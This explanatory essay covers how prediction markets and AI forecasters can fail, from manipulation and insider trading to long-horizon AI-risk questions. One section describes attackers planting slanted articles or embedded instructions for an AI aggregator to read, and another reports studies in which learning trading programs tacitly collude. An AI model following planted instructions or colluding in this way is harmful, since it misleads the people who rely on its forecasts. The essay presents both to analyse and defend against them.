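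Correlated errors damage Galanis's markets in a different way. His agents hold different facts, so even three copies of one model can learn from each other. But the copies reason alike, so if one misreads an unchanged price, the others probably will too. Teams with a wider mix of abilities had fewer markets that failed badly, but their typical market was no more accurate.

Markets with unskilled traders can work surprisingly well when the traders' mistakes are independent, because they cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, notes that agents with the same training data or underlying model may not make independent mistakes.

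### When AI systems set prices or speculate

AI systems can also act as the dealer. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) put two self-teaching programs in the position of Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, selling to customers who might be better informed. Each program keeps an estimate of the profit from every price it could charge. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, which it does less often over time.

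After a million customers, the programs had correctly learned to charge more when customers were better informed, but their prices were far too high. The asset was worth either 0 or 4 with equal probability, and a dealer would have broken even at a price of 2.68. Over 1,000 runs the programs settled on an average price of 4.97, which is more than the asset could be worth. Customers still bought because the model gives them private reasons to want the asset, so anyone who read such a price as a forecast would be badly misled. The markup would probably be smaller in a prediction market, because bettors who only want to profit from a forecast would refuse to buy at that price.

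The two programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They weren't colluding, since neither could take past prices into account. When both charged 5, each earned an average of 0.30 per customer, and a program that cut its price to 4.90 would have earned 0.59. But a single trial of a lower price often goes badly, because the customer doesn't buy or the asset turns out to be worth 4. By the time prices had come down a little, the programs were experimenting too rarely to learn that further cuts were still profitable. Adding more programs brought prices closer to break-even. Colliard and colleagues also found that the programs raised prices quickly when the risk from informed customers grew and left them unchanged when it shrank.

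Other algorithms do learn to collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms that sold ordinary goods and set prices with a newer type of learning algorithm. The algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they learned to punish price cuts severely enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable.

Collusion among traders is a more direct threat to a forecast, because it keeps information out of the price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a few speculators who receive news about an asset and trade alongside uninformed customers. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. A speculator who buys heavily on good news pushes the price towards the asset's true value, which reduces the profit. If all the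 speculators buy less, the price stays further from that value and they earn more in total, although each could gain for a while by buying more.

The speculators were simple learning programs that could not communicate, and they learned to hold back in two ways. In markets where prices were informative, they traded lightly as long as the last price had moved only moderately on the news. After a large move they all traded heavily, which eliminated the extra profit and so punished any program that had stopped holding back. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". In noisier markets, the programs held back because of what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A program that had bad luck with a few large trades lowered its estimate of their value and stopped making them, so it never got the results that would have corrected the estimate.

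Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the simulations contain no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about the word and matters to lawyers, but it makes no difference to someone who reads the price as a forecast, because the price lacks the speculators' information whether or not their behavior is called collusion.

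It is less clear whether agents built on language models would behave like this, since they don't learn to trade from a million rounds of trial and error. Galanis cites two experiments. In Henning and colleagues (2025), language models priced an asset close to its true value in a setting where human traders reliably produce bubbles. In Saxena and colleagues (2026), some models produced bubbles, and more advanced models learned to exploit weaker ones.

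The choice of market can remove part of traders' motive for holding back. Dou and colleagues' speculators profit from uninformed customers, and that profit lasts longer if the price adjusts less. Under an LMSR, by contrast, traders who share a belief maximize their expected combined profit by moving the price all the way to that belief. Holding back could still be profitable for an agent that hoped to gain at the others' expense, or that expected someone to push the price the wrong way first.

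## How can each kind of price be manipulated?

Some traders withhold true information from a price, and other people may want to add false information, because a published probability affects what its readers do. *ForesightFlow* (2026) notes that journalists, donors and institutions now cite prediction-market prices when they respond to political and economic uncertainty. A candidate whose price rises from 20% to 35% may therefore keep donors who would otherwise have left. Critics of a US government plan for a market on geopolitical events, which was cancelled in 2003, feared that terrorists would place bets to distract from their real targets.

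### Paying to move a price

On an exchange, someone who wants a false price has to buy contracts for more than they are worth, and the seller profits. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50% and people trade through an LMSR with b = 100. A manipulator who pushes the price from 50% to 80% expects to lose about $22.30. A trader who knows the true chance can push the price back and expects to gain the same amount. Together, the two trades leave the sponsor's cost unchanged.

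Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They adapt Albert Kyle's standard model of share trading, in which a market maker sees only the total of all orders and can't tell informed orders from the rest. If everyone expects the manipulator to buy about 1,000 contracts, the market maker subtracts 1,000 from the total, so those purchases don't move the price. If nobody knows which way the manipulator will push, the manipulator's orders add noise that helps hide informed trades. In Kyle's model, when the noise doubles, an informed trader trades and earns twice as much, while the price reveals the same share of what the trader knows. The higher profit leads more people to do research, and their trades make the price more accurate.

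Laboratory experiments have given conflicting results on whether this happens. In one that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders earned a bonus for a higher price. They bid higher, but the other traders allowed for it, and prices were no less accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that manipulators could destroy the market's ability to pool information when they had plenty of money and cared only about misleading people who relied on the price.

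Historical evidence mostly suggests that market prices recover from manipulation. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied speculative attacks, which are large trades that aim to change a price and reflect no information about the event. They looked at Wall Street election betting between 1880 and 1944, where party operatives were active, and at two modern exchanges, the Iowa Electronic Market and TradeSports. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. However, nobody knows where the Wall Street prices would have gone without the attacks. Rhode and Strumpf's own experiment on the Iowa exchange avoided that problem but consisted of only 15 bets in two linked markets.

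A manipulator can also keep spending money to distort an exchange price. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined every transaction in the 2012 presidential market on the now-closed exchange Intrade. One trader lost around $4 million backing Mitt Romney, possibly to make the race look closer than it was. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from exchanges that strictly limited each trader's position. Such limits stop anyone from spending $4 million to distort a price, but Polymarket doesn't have them.

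### Small shocks that last

Small distortions are harder to remove because correcting them earns traders little. In the LMSR example, pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs the manipulator an expected 50 cents, and a trader who pushes it back earns the same 50 cents in expectation.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested such small distortions on Manifold, the play-money exchange. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. In the first group they bought Yes until the price rose five percentage points, in the second they bought No until it fell five, and in the third they did not trade. Prices in the first two groups therefore started about ten points apart.

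| Time after the bets | Gap between the two groups (points) | Share of the original gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | about 10 | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Other traders pushed prices back, but mostly in the first week. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the rest of the change lasted because traders learn from the price. If people give the displayed price some weight when they form their beliefs, a false price changes those beliefs, and the traders who should correct it partly come to agree with it. A five-point change may also have worked because the new price still looked plausible, whereas a forty-point jump would have made people suspicious.

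Rasooly and Rozzi left out of their experiment any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, worth $2 at the time, to move by five points. A $2 bet that moves a price from 50% to 55% buys contracts at an average of 52.5 cents. If they were worth 50 cents, the bettor expected to lose about 10 cents, and anyone who corrected the price could expect to earn only those 10 cents. The markets had an average of 27 traders and a volume worth about $19. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism needs informed traders who expect manipulation and can profit from it, but traders in these markets had no warning and little to gain.

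Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders or more trading, and in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders an independent estimate. A smaller follow-up, in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave similar results. But the experiment is weak evidence about big political markets on Polymarket, where a trader could make a great deal of money by correcting a five-point error.

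The lasting errors were also small. After 60 days each group was off by about 2.8 points, which would raise the expected Brier score by only 0.0008 if the original prices had been right. That matters little over hundreds of questions, but it could change a decision if the price for one question is near the threshold the decision depends on.

A dealer that learns from its customers can be manipulated in the same way. A single bluffing purchase can move the estimate of Glosten and Milgrom's dealer from 50% to 60%, and the buyer expects to lose 10 cents on it. A bookmaker that recognises its customers can give a stranger's bet less weight, and one that ignores the flow of bets can't be manipulated this way.

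Manipulation also does harm by making people distrust prices that nobody has manipulated. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers who used market prices to make decisions underused the information in them when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone had a similar effect and led to worse decisions even when nobody was manipulating the market.

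### Fake trading volume

Wash trading is trading with oneself, or with a partner who reverses the trade, to make a market look busier than it is. It costs little more than the fees. It usually doesn't change the price, but it misleads anyone who trusts a price more because volume is high. It could also affect the probability Polymarket displays, which is the last trade price when the spread is wide.

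*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) searched for wash trades in 6.4 million trades across 600 Polymarket markets. It flagged trades in which the maker and taker were the same account, and pairs of accounts that swapped sides in the same market within a few minutes. The suspect share was 0.97% in the median market, more than 4.5% in one market in ten, and 22.2% in the highest. These are lower bounds, because the method misses groups of three or more accounts. In 2025, Columbia University researchers looked for clusters of accounts that traded mainly with each other and estimated that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over its history.

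Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so outsiders can run such checks, which Kalshi's public data don't allow.

### Insiders at AI companies

Unlike manipulators, who lose money by making a price less accurate, insiders earn money by making it more accurate. Whether exchanges should welcome insiders has become a practical question for AI companies, because people often bet on their launch dates and rankings.

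In the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that the company would release a new model by 13 December. The Information reported that four of them made over $13,000 in total. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes a wider search by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts) as possibly based on inside knowledge of OpenAI. Before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

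Patterns like these are suspicious but don't prove anything about a particular account. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), the study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that traced accurate prices to about 3% of them also identified 1,950 accounts, or about one in 880, that may have traded on non-public information. Any search of so many accounts will catch some that were just lucky.

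OpenAI dismissed at least one employee for using confidential information on "external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", according to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

The largest known case at a technology company involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he used a confidential internal tool to bet on Google-related markets, risking about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and making about $1.2 million. According to Fortune (2026), he bet that the singer d4vd would be the most searched person of the year when Polymarket's odds were near zero. He faces charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering,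 and the complaint contains only allegations.

### Do insiders help or harm the forecast?

In an Axios interview quoted by Gizmodo, Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, defended trading by insiders, praising the exchange for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Insiders' trades can make the price more accurate. If an event is certain to happen and insiders buy until its price rises from 2 cents to 30, the price's Brier score improves from 0.96 to 0.49.

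The improvement may come too late to be useful, though. The wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared less than two days before the news was public. An insider has reason to wait, because an early bet ties up money for longer and leaves more time for plans to change. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts of the form "Will event X occur by date Y?", where staff have an advantage because they know the schedule.

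Insiders' gains also come from other traders, who may leave. Suppose the share of takers who know the outcome of a 50-cent contract doubles from one in five to two in five. Under Bartlett and O'Hara's condition for a market maker to stay in business, each of the other takers must then overpay by 28 cents, up from almost 9. Few people will accept such a price for long. Market makers then withdraw or widen their spreads, which makes the forecast worse on all the days when no insider is trading.

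The most serious objection is that some insiders can cause the event. Someone who buys contracts at 5 cents makes a profit of 19 times their stake if the event happens, so the temptation to cause it is greatest for events that everyone else thinks unlikely. A manager who can postpone a product launch can bet against an on-time launch and then postpone it. The price would become more accurate as a forecast, but only because the bet had led the manager to change the outcome. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, a law-firm article by Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), separates this structural risk from the informational risk that someone uses an employer's secrets. In one such case, Kalshi banned a former candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own candidacy.

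A bookmaker loses its own money when insiders win bets, so it limits stakes and watches its customers. Insiders can't win money from a forecaster that takes no bets, so they have no financial reason to tell it what they know, though they still can.

### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates Kalshi and other licensed exchanges. Its Rule 180.1 bans fraud in commodity trading but, as Levin and colleagues explain, not all trading on non-public information. A trader generally breaks the rule only by obtaining or using confidential information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. It makes sense for commodity law to be looser than securities law here, because a grain company that hedges its own harvest knows more about that harvest than anyone else.

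Under that rule, an OpenAI employee who bets on a secret launch date against company policy is probably breaking the law. It is much less clear whether an employee with the company's permission would be, because they would not be deceiving their employer. The exchange's own rules could still forbid the trade. Levin and colleagues observe that some exchanges ban more than the authorities may be able to prosecute.

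Enforcement began in earnest in 2026:

- In February the CFTC issued an advisory after two disciplinary cases at Kalshi, as the law firm Willkie (2026) reports. In one of them Kalshi had noticed about $4,000 of trades with "near-perfect" success and accused a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, whom his company then fired, according to Pollard (2026), in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*.
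- In April it brought its first insider-trading case over a prediction market, against a US soldier accused of using classified intelligence to bet on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.
- In May federal prosecutors announced the charges against Spagnuolo, who lives in Switzerland and had traded on Polymarket.

The CFTC's enforcement director, Miller, has rejected the "myth" that insider trading is allowed on prediction markets. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), he reasons that event contracts are swaps (a type of derivative) and so fall under the commission's anti-fraud powers. Greenberg Traurig reports that he also regards the exchanges as the first line of defence. Both large exchanges tightened their rules in March. According to Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, Kalshi began blocking politicians, athletes and others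 from certain markets, and Polymarket banned trading on stolen secrets, on illegal tips and by people who can shape the outcome. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that in October the CFTC proposed rules to codify its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, which it believes states cannot regulate.

Employers have moved more slowly. *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (Semafor, 2026) reported in March that few of the more than 100 companies, banks and other firms Semafor had approached had explicit rules, though OpenAI did. By November, at least half of the largest US banks limited their staff's personal bets (Haque, *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*, 2026), and Apple had restricted betting by employees and contractors (AppleInsider, *Apple officially restricts employee participation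 in prediction markets*, 2026).

These rules protect other traders and employers' secrets, but they also keep some information out of the forecast. Law-abiding employees stop trading, and those who continue have more reason to hide, for example by opening a new wallet shortly before the news.

### Who rules on the outcome

Someone must decide how each question came out, and a manipulator can make far more money by influencing that person than by moving the price. Pushing up a price loses the manipulator money when the question settles, but a false ruling of Yes pays $1 on every Yes contract they hold, including those bought for 2 cents.

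Who decides a market's outcome depends on the site. Kalshi settles its own markets, and on Manifold the user who wrote the question usually settles it. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. One of its markets in March 2025 was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. It settled as Yes although the two countries had signed nothing, and according to press reports, a single holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket did not refund the traders who lost.

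Doubts about settlement affect a price before the ruling, because traders forecast the ruling and not the event. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and traders think that if it doesn't happen there is a 10% chance of a mistaken Yes. Ignoring mistakes in the other direction, a contract that pays $1 for Yes is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 dollars, or 14.5 cents. Someone who reads that price as the event's probability would think the event almost three times as likely as it is. If the event had a 90% chance, the same risk would raise the price by only one cent, to 91 cents.

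Bookmakers settle their own bets and save money when they rule against the customer, though a football score leaves little room for dispute. A forecaster judged only by its accuracy score has a similar conflict of interest if it writes or settles its own questions, since a generous ruling improves its record. The remedy is to have someone with no stake in the ruling make it, which is easier to arrange for a forecaster than for an exchange where millions of dollars depend on the answer.

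### A forecaster with something to gain

A single price-setter can be wrong on purpose without anyone else pushing. The algebra of the Brier score gives a rough measure of how much money it takes. Suppose a forecaster loses S dollars for each unit of Brier score and gains g dollars from some outside interest for each unit by which it raises its published probability. If it believes q and publishes p, it expects to lose S(p − q)² for inaccuracy and to gain g(p − q). Its best choice is

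p = q + g/(2S)

With S at $1,000 and g at $200, the forecaster adds ten points to its honest estimate, losing $10 in expected score but earning $20 from the outside interest. A scoring rule therefore keeps a forecaster honest only if the score is worth much more than the outside interest. That interest could be a bribe, shares in a company that the forecast affects, a consulting contract or a political cause.

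If an exchange price is ten points too high, other traders can profit by selling. Nobody profits from correcting a published forecast unless the forecaster accepts bets, so an error in the forecast can last until the question settles.

A consistent bias is easy to find afterwards in a forecaster's record. If a forecaster always adds ten points, a test on about 200 settled questions with outcomes near even has an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a five-point bias with the same probability takes about 800 questions. But an audit can't catch a forecaster that is honest on 199 questions and adds 30 points to the one that matters, because this would raise its expected average Brier score by only 0.00045.

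Sponsors can influence a published forecast without asking anyone to change a number. If the developer of a system like Bridgewater's ran its ten forecasts and published only the highest, the result would typically be about ten points above the average, even though every forecast was honest. A sponsor can also choose which questions to ask or delay an unwelcome answer. Requiring the forecaster to commit in advance to a number of runs and a publication date, and to log every run publicly, prevents most of this.

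### Forecasts that protect a reputation

A forecaster may also distort its forecasts to look good. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied two versions of this problem in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006).

When an audience judges forecasters' talent from their forecasts and the outcomes, and takes the forecasts at face value, forecasters do best by staying close to the conventional view, because an unusual forecast is more likely to turn out badly wrong. Someone whose evidence points to 30% might publish 15% when everybody else says 10%. Once the audience allows for this habit, the forecasts are no longer biased on average but become vague. This loss of information doesn't show up on a calibration chart, but it does show up in the resolution part of the Brier score.

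When forecasters compete for one prize, they exaggerate. Suppose ten people all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and the best Brier score on that question wins. If all ten report 60%, each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize. If one reports 90% while the others report 60%, that person wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest forecasts on its own, but giving a prize only to the best score removes that incentive. Contests between AI forecasters have the same weakness when only the top places win prizes and there are few questions.

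The Weather Channel's rain forecasts are a famous example of bias in the public's favour. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. People blame the forecaster for unexpected rain but rarely complain about unexpected sunshine. A viewer who knows about this bias can read 20% as 5%, but the correction works only if the forecaster faces the same kind of complaint every day.

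### What an AI aggregator reads

An AI aggregator is more vulnerable to planted text than a bookmaker's staff, because it reads large amounts of writing by strangers. Someone can publish false or slanted articles for it to find, or text containing instructions that a language model may follow as if its user had written them.

Averaging protects against this only if the agents read different things. Suppose ten agents would each forecast 30%, and a misleading article raises the forecast of any agent that reads it to 50%. If three agents find it, the average is 36%. If all ten do, it is 50%, and their agreement makes the forecast look more reliable than it is. A supervisor agent that looks for disagreements would find none. Statistical correction can also enlarge the error. With Bridgewater's formula, the corrected forecast would be 19% without the article and 50% with it, a shift of 31 points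 instead of 20.

The attacker pays only to write and place the material, whereas a manipulator on an exchange loses more the further the price moves from the truth. One successful attack also changes the whole forecast. On an exchange, human traders who saw the same material might doubt it, and each would profit by being the first to expose it. If the traders were all AIs built on one model, the exchange would lose much of that protection, because the AIs would tend to believe the same things.

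The aggregator is easier to examine afterwards than a market. Its operator can store every page the aggregator read and rerun the forecast without a suspect source, while nobody can rerun a market without one of its traders. If removing one article lowers the forecast from 50% to 19%, a person should check that article before anyone relies on the forecast. This check requires the operator to keep the records and let outsiders see them, and it works less well against many small pieces of slanted writing than against one large lie.

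An aggregator may use market prices as an input. If it gives the exchange two-thirds of the weight, as in Bridgewater's best mixture, a five-point push on the exchange price moves the published forecast by more than three points. Traders may then take that forecast as confirmation of the false price. Rasooly and Rozzi's markets resisted manipulation better when Metaculus offered its own estimate, so an aggregator is most useful as a check if it publishes a forecast made without using the price, alongside any forecast that mixes the two.

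## What changes when the question is about AI risk?

Bets on elections and football matches settle on a known date, and the winners get paid. Some questions about AI risk can be settled the same way, such as whether a government will block the release of a model this year. Others concern events that may be decades away. Conditional questions ask how likely a disaster would be if something else happened first, such as a technical advance or a new law, and they never settle if that condition isn't met. If the question is about a catastrophe, the people who bet correctly may not live to be paid.

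The table gives an example of each type with the median expert's forecast. The forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), except the one for the epidemic question, which comes from the institute's separate survey on biological risk.

| Type of question | Example | Median expert's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term event | The US, UK or EU restricts the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 |
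| Some years off | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 |
| Conditional | A human-caused epidemic in a given year, if language models reach certain capabilities | 1.5%, against 0.3% otherwise |
| Catastrophe | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### What exchanges and panels cover

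Real-money exchanges mostly offer near-term questions. A contributor to Asterisk found dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million of trading, compared with $3.8 billion in markets that track risks such as wars and bank failures. The AI markets are bets on which company will have the top model on a certain date. Kalshi's weekly version settles on the rankings of Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. The contributor judged these markets too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation, and noted that a story has to be big news before it attracts enough traders, so exchanges can monitor a known risk but seldom detect a new one.

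In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* listed important questions that the exchanges neglect, including whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers did not intend) and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Such questions take too long to settle, depend on a condition, or have no clear test.

Researchers have used panels of forecasters instead. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent several months forecasting, writing out their reasoning and trying to persuade each other for prizes. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential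 Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Some of this gap may reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, versus a fifth of the superforecasters.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their reasons, but this did not close the gap between them. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. An average across the two groups depends mostly on how many people from each the organiser invited.

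Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave the AI-driven harm event in the table a 70% chance by 2050, and the public gave it 35%. Experts thought that if the event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, which implies an overall chance of about 31% by then.

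Like Bridgewater's aggregator, these panels combine forecasts with a formula and take no bets. Their members can answer a question about 2100 immediately, whereas an exchange has to find people willing to bet money on it.

### What a ten-year wait does to a price

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a certain AI disaster happens within ten years. The true chance is 1%, but the price is 10 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can buy No for 90 cents and has a 99% chance of receiving $1 in ten years. But 90 cents in government bonds at 4% a year would grow to $1.33, so the trader does better to buy bonds than to correct the price.

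Let p be the true chance, P the price, r the annual return on safe assets and T the number of years. If the platform pays no interest on stakes, buying No beats the bonds only if

1 − p > (1 − P)(1 + r)ᵀ

and buying Yes beats them only if

p > P(1 + r)ᵀ

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, the market takes ten years to resolve, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, correcting the price is worthwhile only if it is above about 33% or below about 0.7%. Any price in between can last, even if every trader knows the true chance.

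| Years until settlement | Buying No pays if the price is above | Buying Yes pays if the price is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 12% | 0.89% |
| 10 | 33% | 0.68% |
| 25 | 63% | 0.38% |

A trader could sell the contract as soon as the price moved instead of holding it for ten years. But that requires a buyer at the new price, and every later buyer faces the same calculation over a slightly shorter period.

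Interest on stakes changes the result. In late 2024, Kalshi began paying interest on customers' cash and open positions, at a variable rate that started at around 4%. In 2025, Polymarket began paying 4% a year on positions in some long-running markets. Betfair pays no interest on stakes. If the platform matches the return on bonds, the gap disappears and any price other than 1% is worth correcting. If it pays 3% when bonds pay 4%, buying No is worthwhile only if the price is above about 10%.

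Even full interest may not be enough, because people who take risks usually want more than the return on bonds. A trader who earns 4% a year on the stake but could expect 8% elsewhere will buy No only if the price of Yes is above about 32%. The trader also has to trust that the platform will still be in business and paying interest in ten years.

A forecaster that only publishes a number avoids the problem, because it stakes no money and can post 1% on the first day. But if a dealer that takes bets mistakenly quotes 10%, customers who know better have no more reason to lock up their money with it than with an exchange. The dealer could attract them by investing their stakes and paying them interest. It could also invest the reserve it keeps for paying winners.

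### Winnings that nobody can spend

In a catastrophe, money may be worthless to the people who win it. Suppose a trader values a dollar received after a catastrophe at a fraction s of a dollar received in normal times. If the trader puts the chance of the catastrophe at p, a Yes contract is worth buying only at a price below

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

With p at 10% and s at 1, a buyer's limit is 10 cents, as for any other event. If winnings would be worth a tenth as much, the limit falls to 1.1 cents, and if they would be worthless, it falls to zero. The same formula gives the lowest price that sellers of Yes will accept. They lose money only in a world where it would be worth little to them, so they will sell at almost any price. Buyers and sellers both push the price down, so a reader who sees 1% can't tell whether the traders believe 1% or 10%.

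A dealer also has an incentive to underprice extinction risk. If it sells Yes at a tenth of a cent when the true chance is 10%, it keeps the customers' money as long as humanity survives, and nobody can collect if humanity dies out. Scoring the dealer's forecasts instead doesn't fix this. If the true chance is q and judges can compute a Brier score only when humanity survives, a forecaster who reports p expects a penalty of (1 − q)p². The rule is no longer proper, because that penalty is smallest at p = 0 for any q below 1.

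This problem grows with the severity of the catastrophe. After an accident that killed 50 people, exchanges would pay out as usual. If a tenth of humanity died, most bettors would still be alive, but the platform, its bank or the currency might have failed. Winnings are certain to be useless only if humanity goes extinct.

One answer is to pay the person betting on doom in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who feared it. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Caplan could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129 over the 13 years. The bet therefore favours Caplan if the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 is below about 35%, and Yudkowsky if it is higher.

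The bet is also a loan, which makes its terms hard to read as a probability. Someone short of cash might accept them without any fear of AI. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay. The usual remedy is to make the borrower lock up $200 as security, but that would leave the borrower with nothing to spend before the catastrophe. Exchanges rely on such security because their customers are strangers. A dealer that checked borrowers' finances, as a bank does, could offer prepaid bets to many people, but its interest rate would cover the risk of ordinary default as well as the risk of catastrophe.

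### Why a good record may not carry over

People trust Betfair's prices or a superforecaster because of their records on questions that have settled. For unlikely events, such a record takes a very long time to build. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of many independent events, and a critic thinks they really happen 2% of the time. The number of settled questions needed to tell a rate of p₀ from a higher rate of p₁, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is about

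n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

For 1% and 2%, n is about 800 questions. The forecaster would expect eight events and the critic sixteen, and chance would typically move either count by three or four. At ten questions a year, the test would take 80 years. The epidemic risks in the first table, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, differ by a factor of five, but distinguishing them using annual records would take around 250 years.

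The questions would also have to be independent, but AI questions rarely are, because so many depend on how fast the technology improves.

The choice of scoring rule matters more for rare events than for ordinary ones. A forecaster who says 0.01% when the true chance is 1% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001. The logarithmic score punishes such confidence more, but only if the event happens, in which case the penalty is 9.2 for a forecast of 0.01% and 4.6 for a forecast of 1%.

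A track record on ordinary questions could still help if people who forecast them well also judged distant risks well. The 2022 tournament partly tested this, and 38 of its 172 questions had settled by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that all correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks were close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and neither group's typical member beat a formula that extended the current trend.

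The two groups differed more on AI. Both underestimated progress, but the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. This is a reason to take the experts' higher estimates of AI risk more seriously, but a modest one, because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves could still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

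Later forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was roughly right for four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low for a fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

People also have trouble expressing very small probabilities. In a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds with examples of rare events. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the format, but nobody tested them. An exchange whose smallest price step is one cent has a cruder version of this problem, because no contract can trade between zero and 1%.

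Readers also can't simply apply a correction from ordinary markets. Cheap contracts on Kalshi won less often than their prices implied, which suggests that a 3% price for an AI disaster is too high. But winnings would be worthless after a catastrophe, which suggests that the price is too low. No one has data on how the two effects combine.

### Questions with an "if"

Policymakers mostly want to know what a decision would change. An exchange can offer two contracts, one on the chance of a major AI accident if a law passes and one on the chance if it doesn't, and refund the bets on whichever condition isn't met. Comparing the two prices can give the wrong answer about the law's effect, even when both are perfectly accurate.

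Suppose a law on safety testing would halve the risk of an accident, and there is a 30% chance that AI systems turn out to be dangerous. If they do, the risk is 20% without the law and 10% with it, and lawmakers are 80% likely to pass it. If they don't, the risk is 2% without the law and 1% with it, and lawmakers are 20% likely to pass it. AI systems are dangerous in most of the cases where the law passes, so the accurate conditional prices are 6.7% with the law and 3.7% without it. These prices make the law appear to nearly double the risk, even though it halves the risk in both cases.

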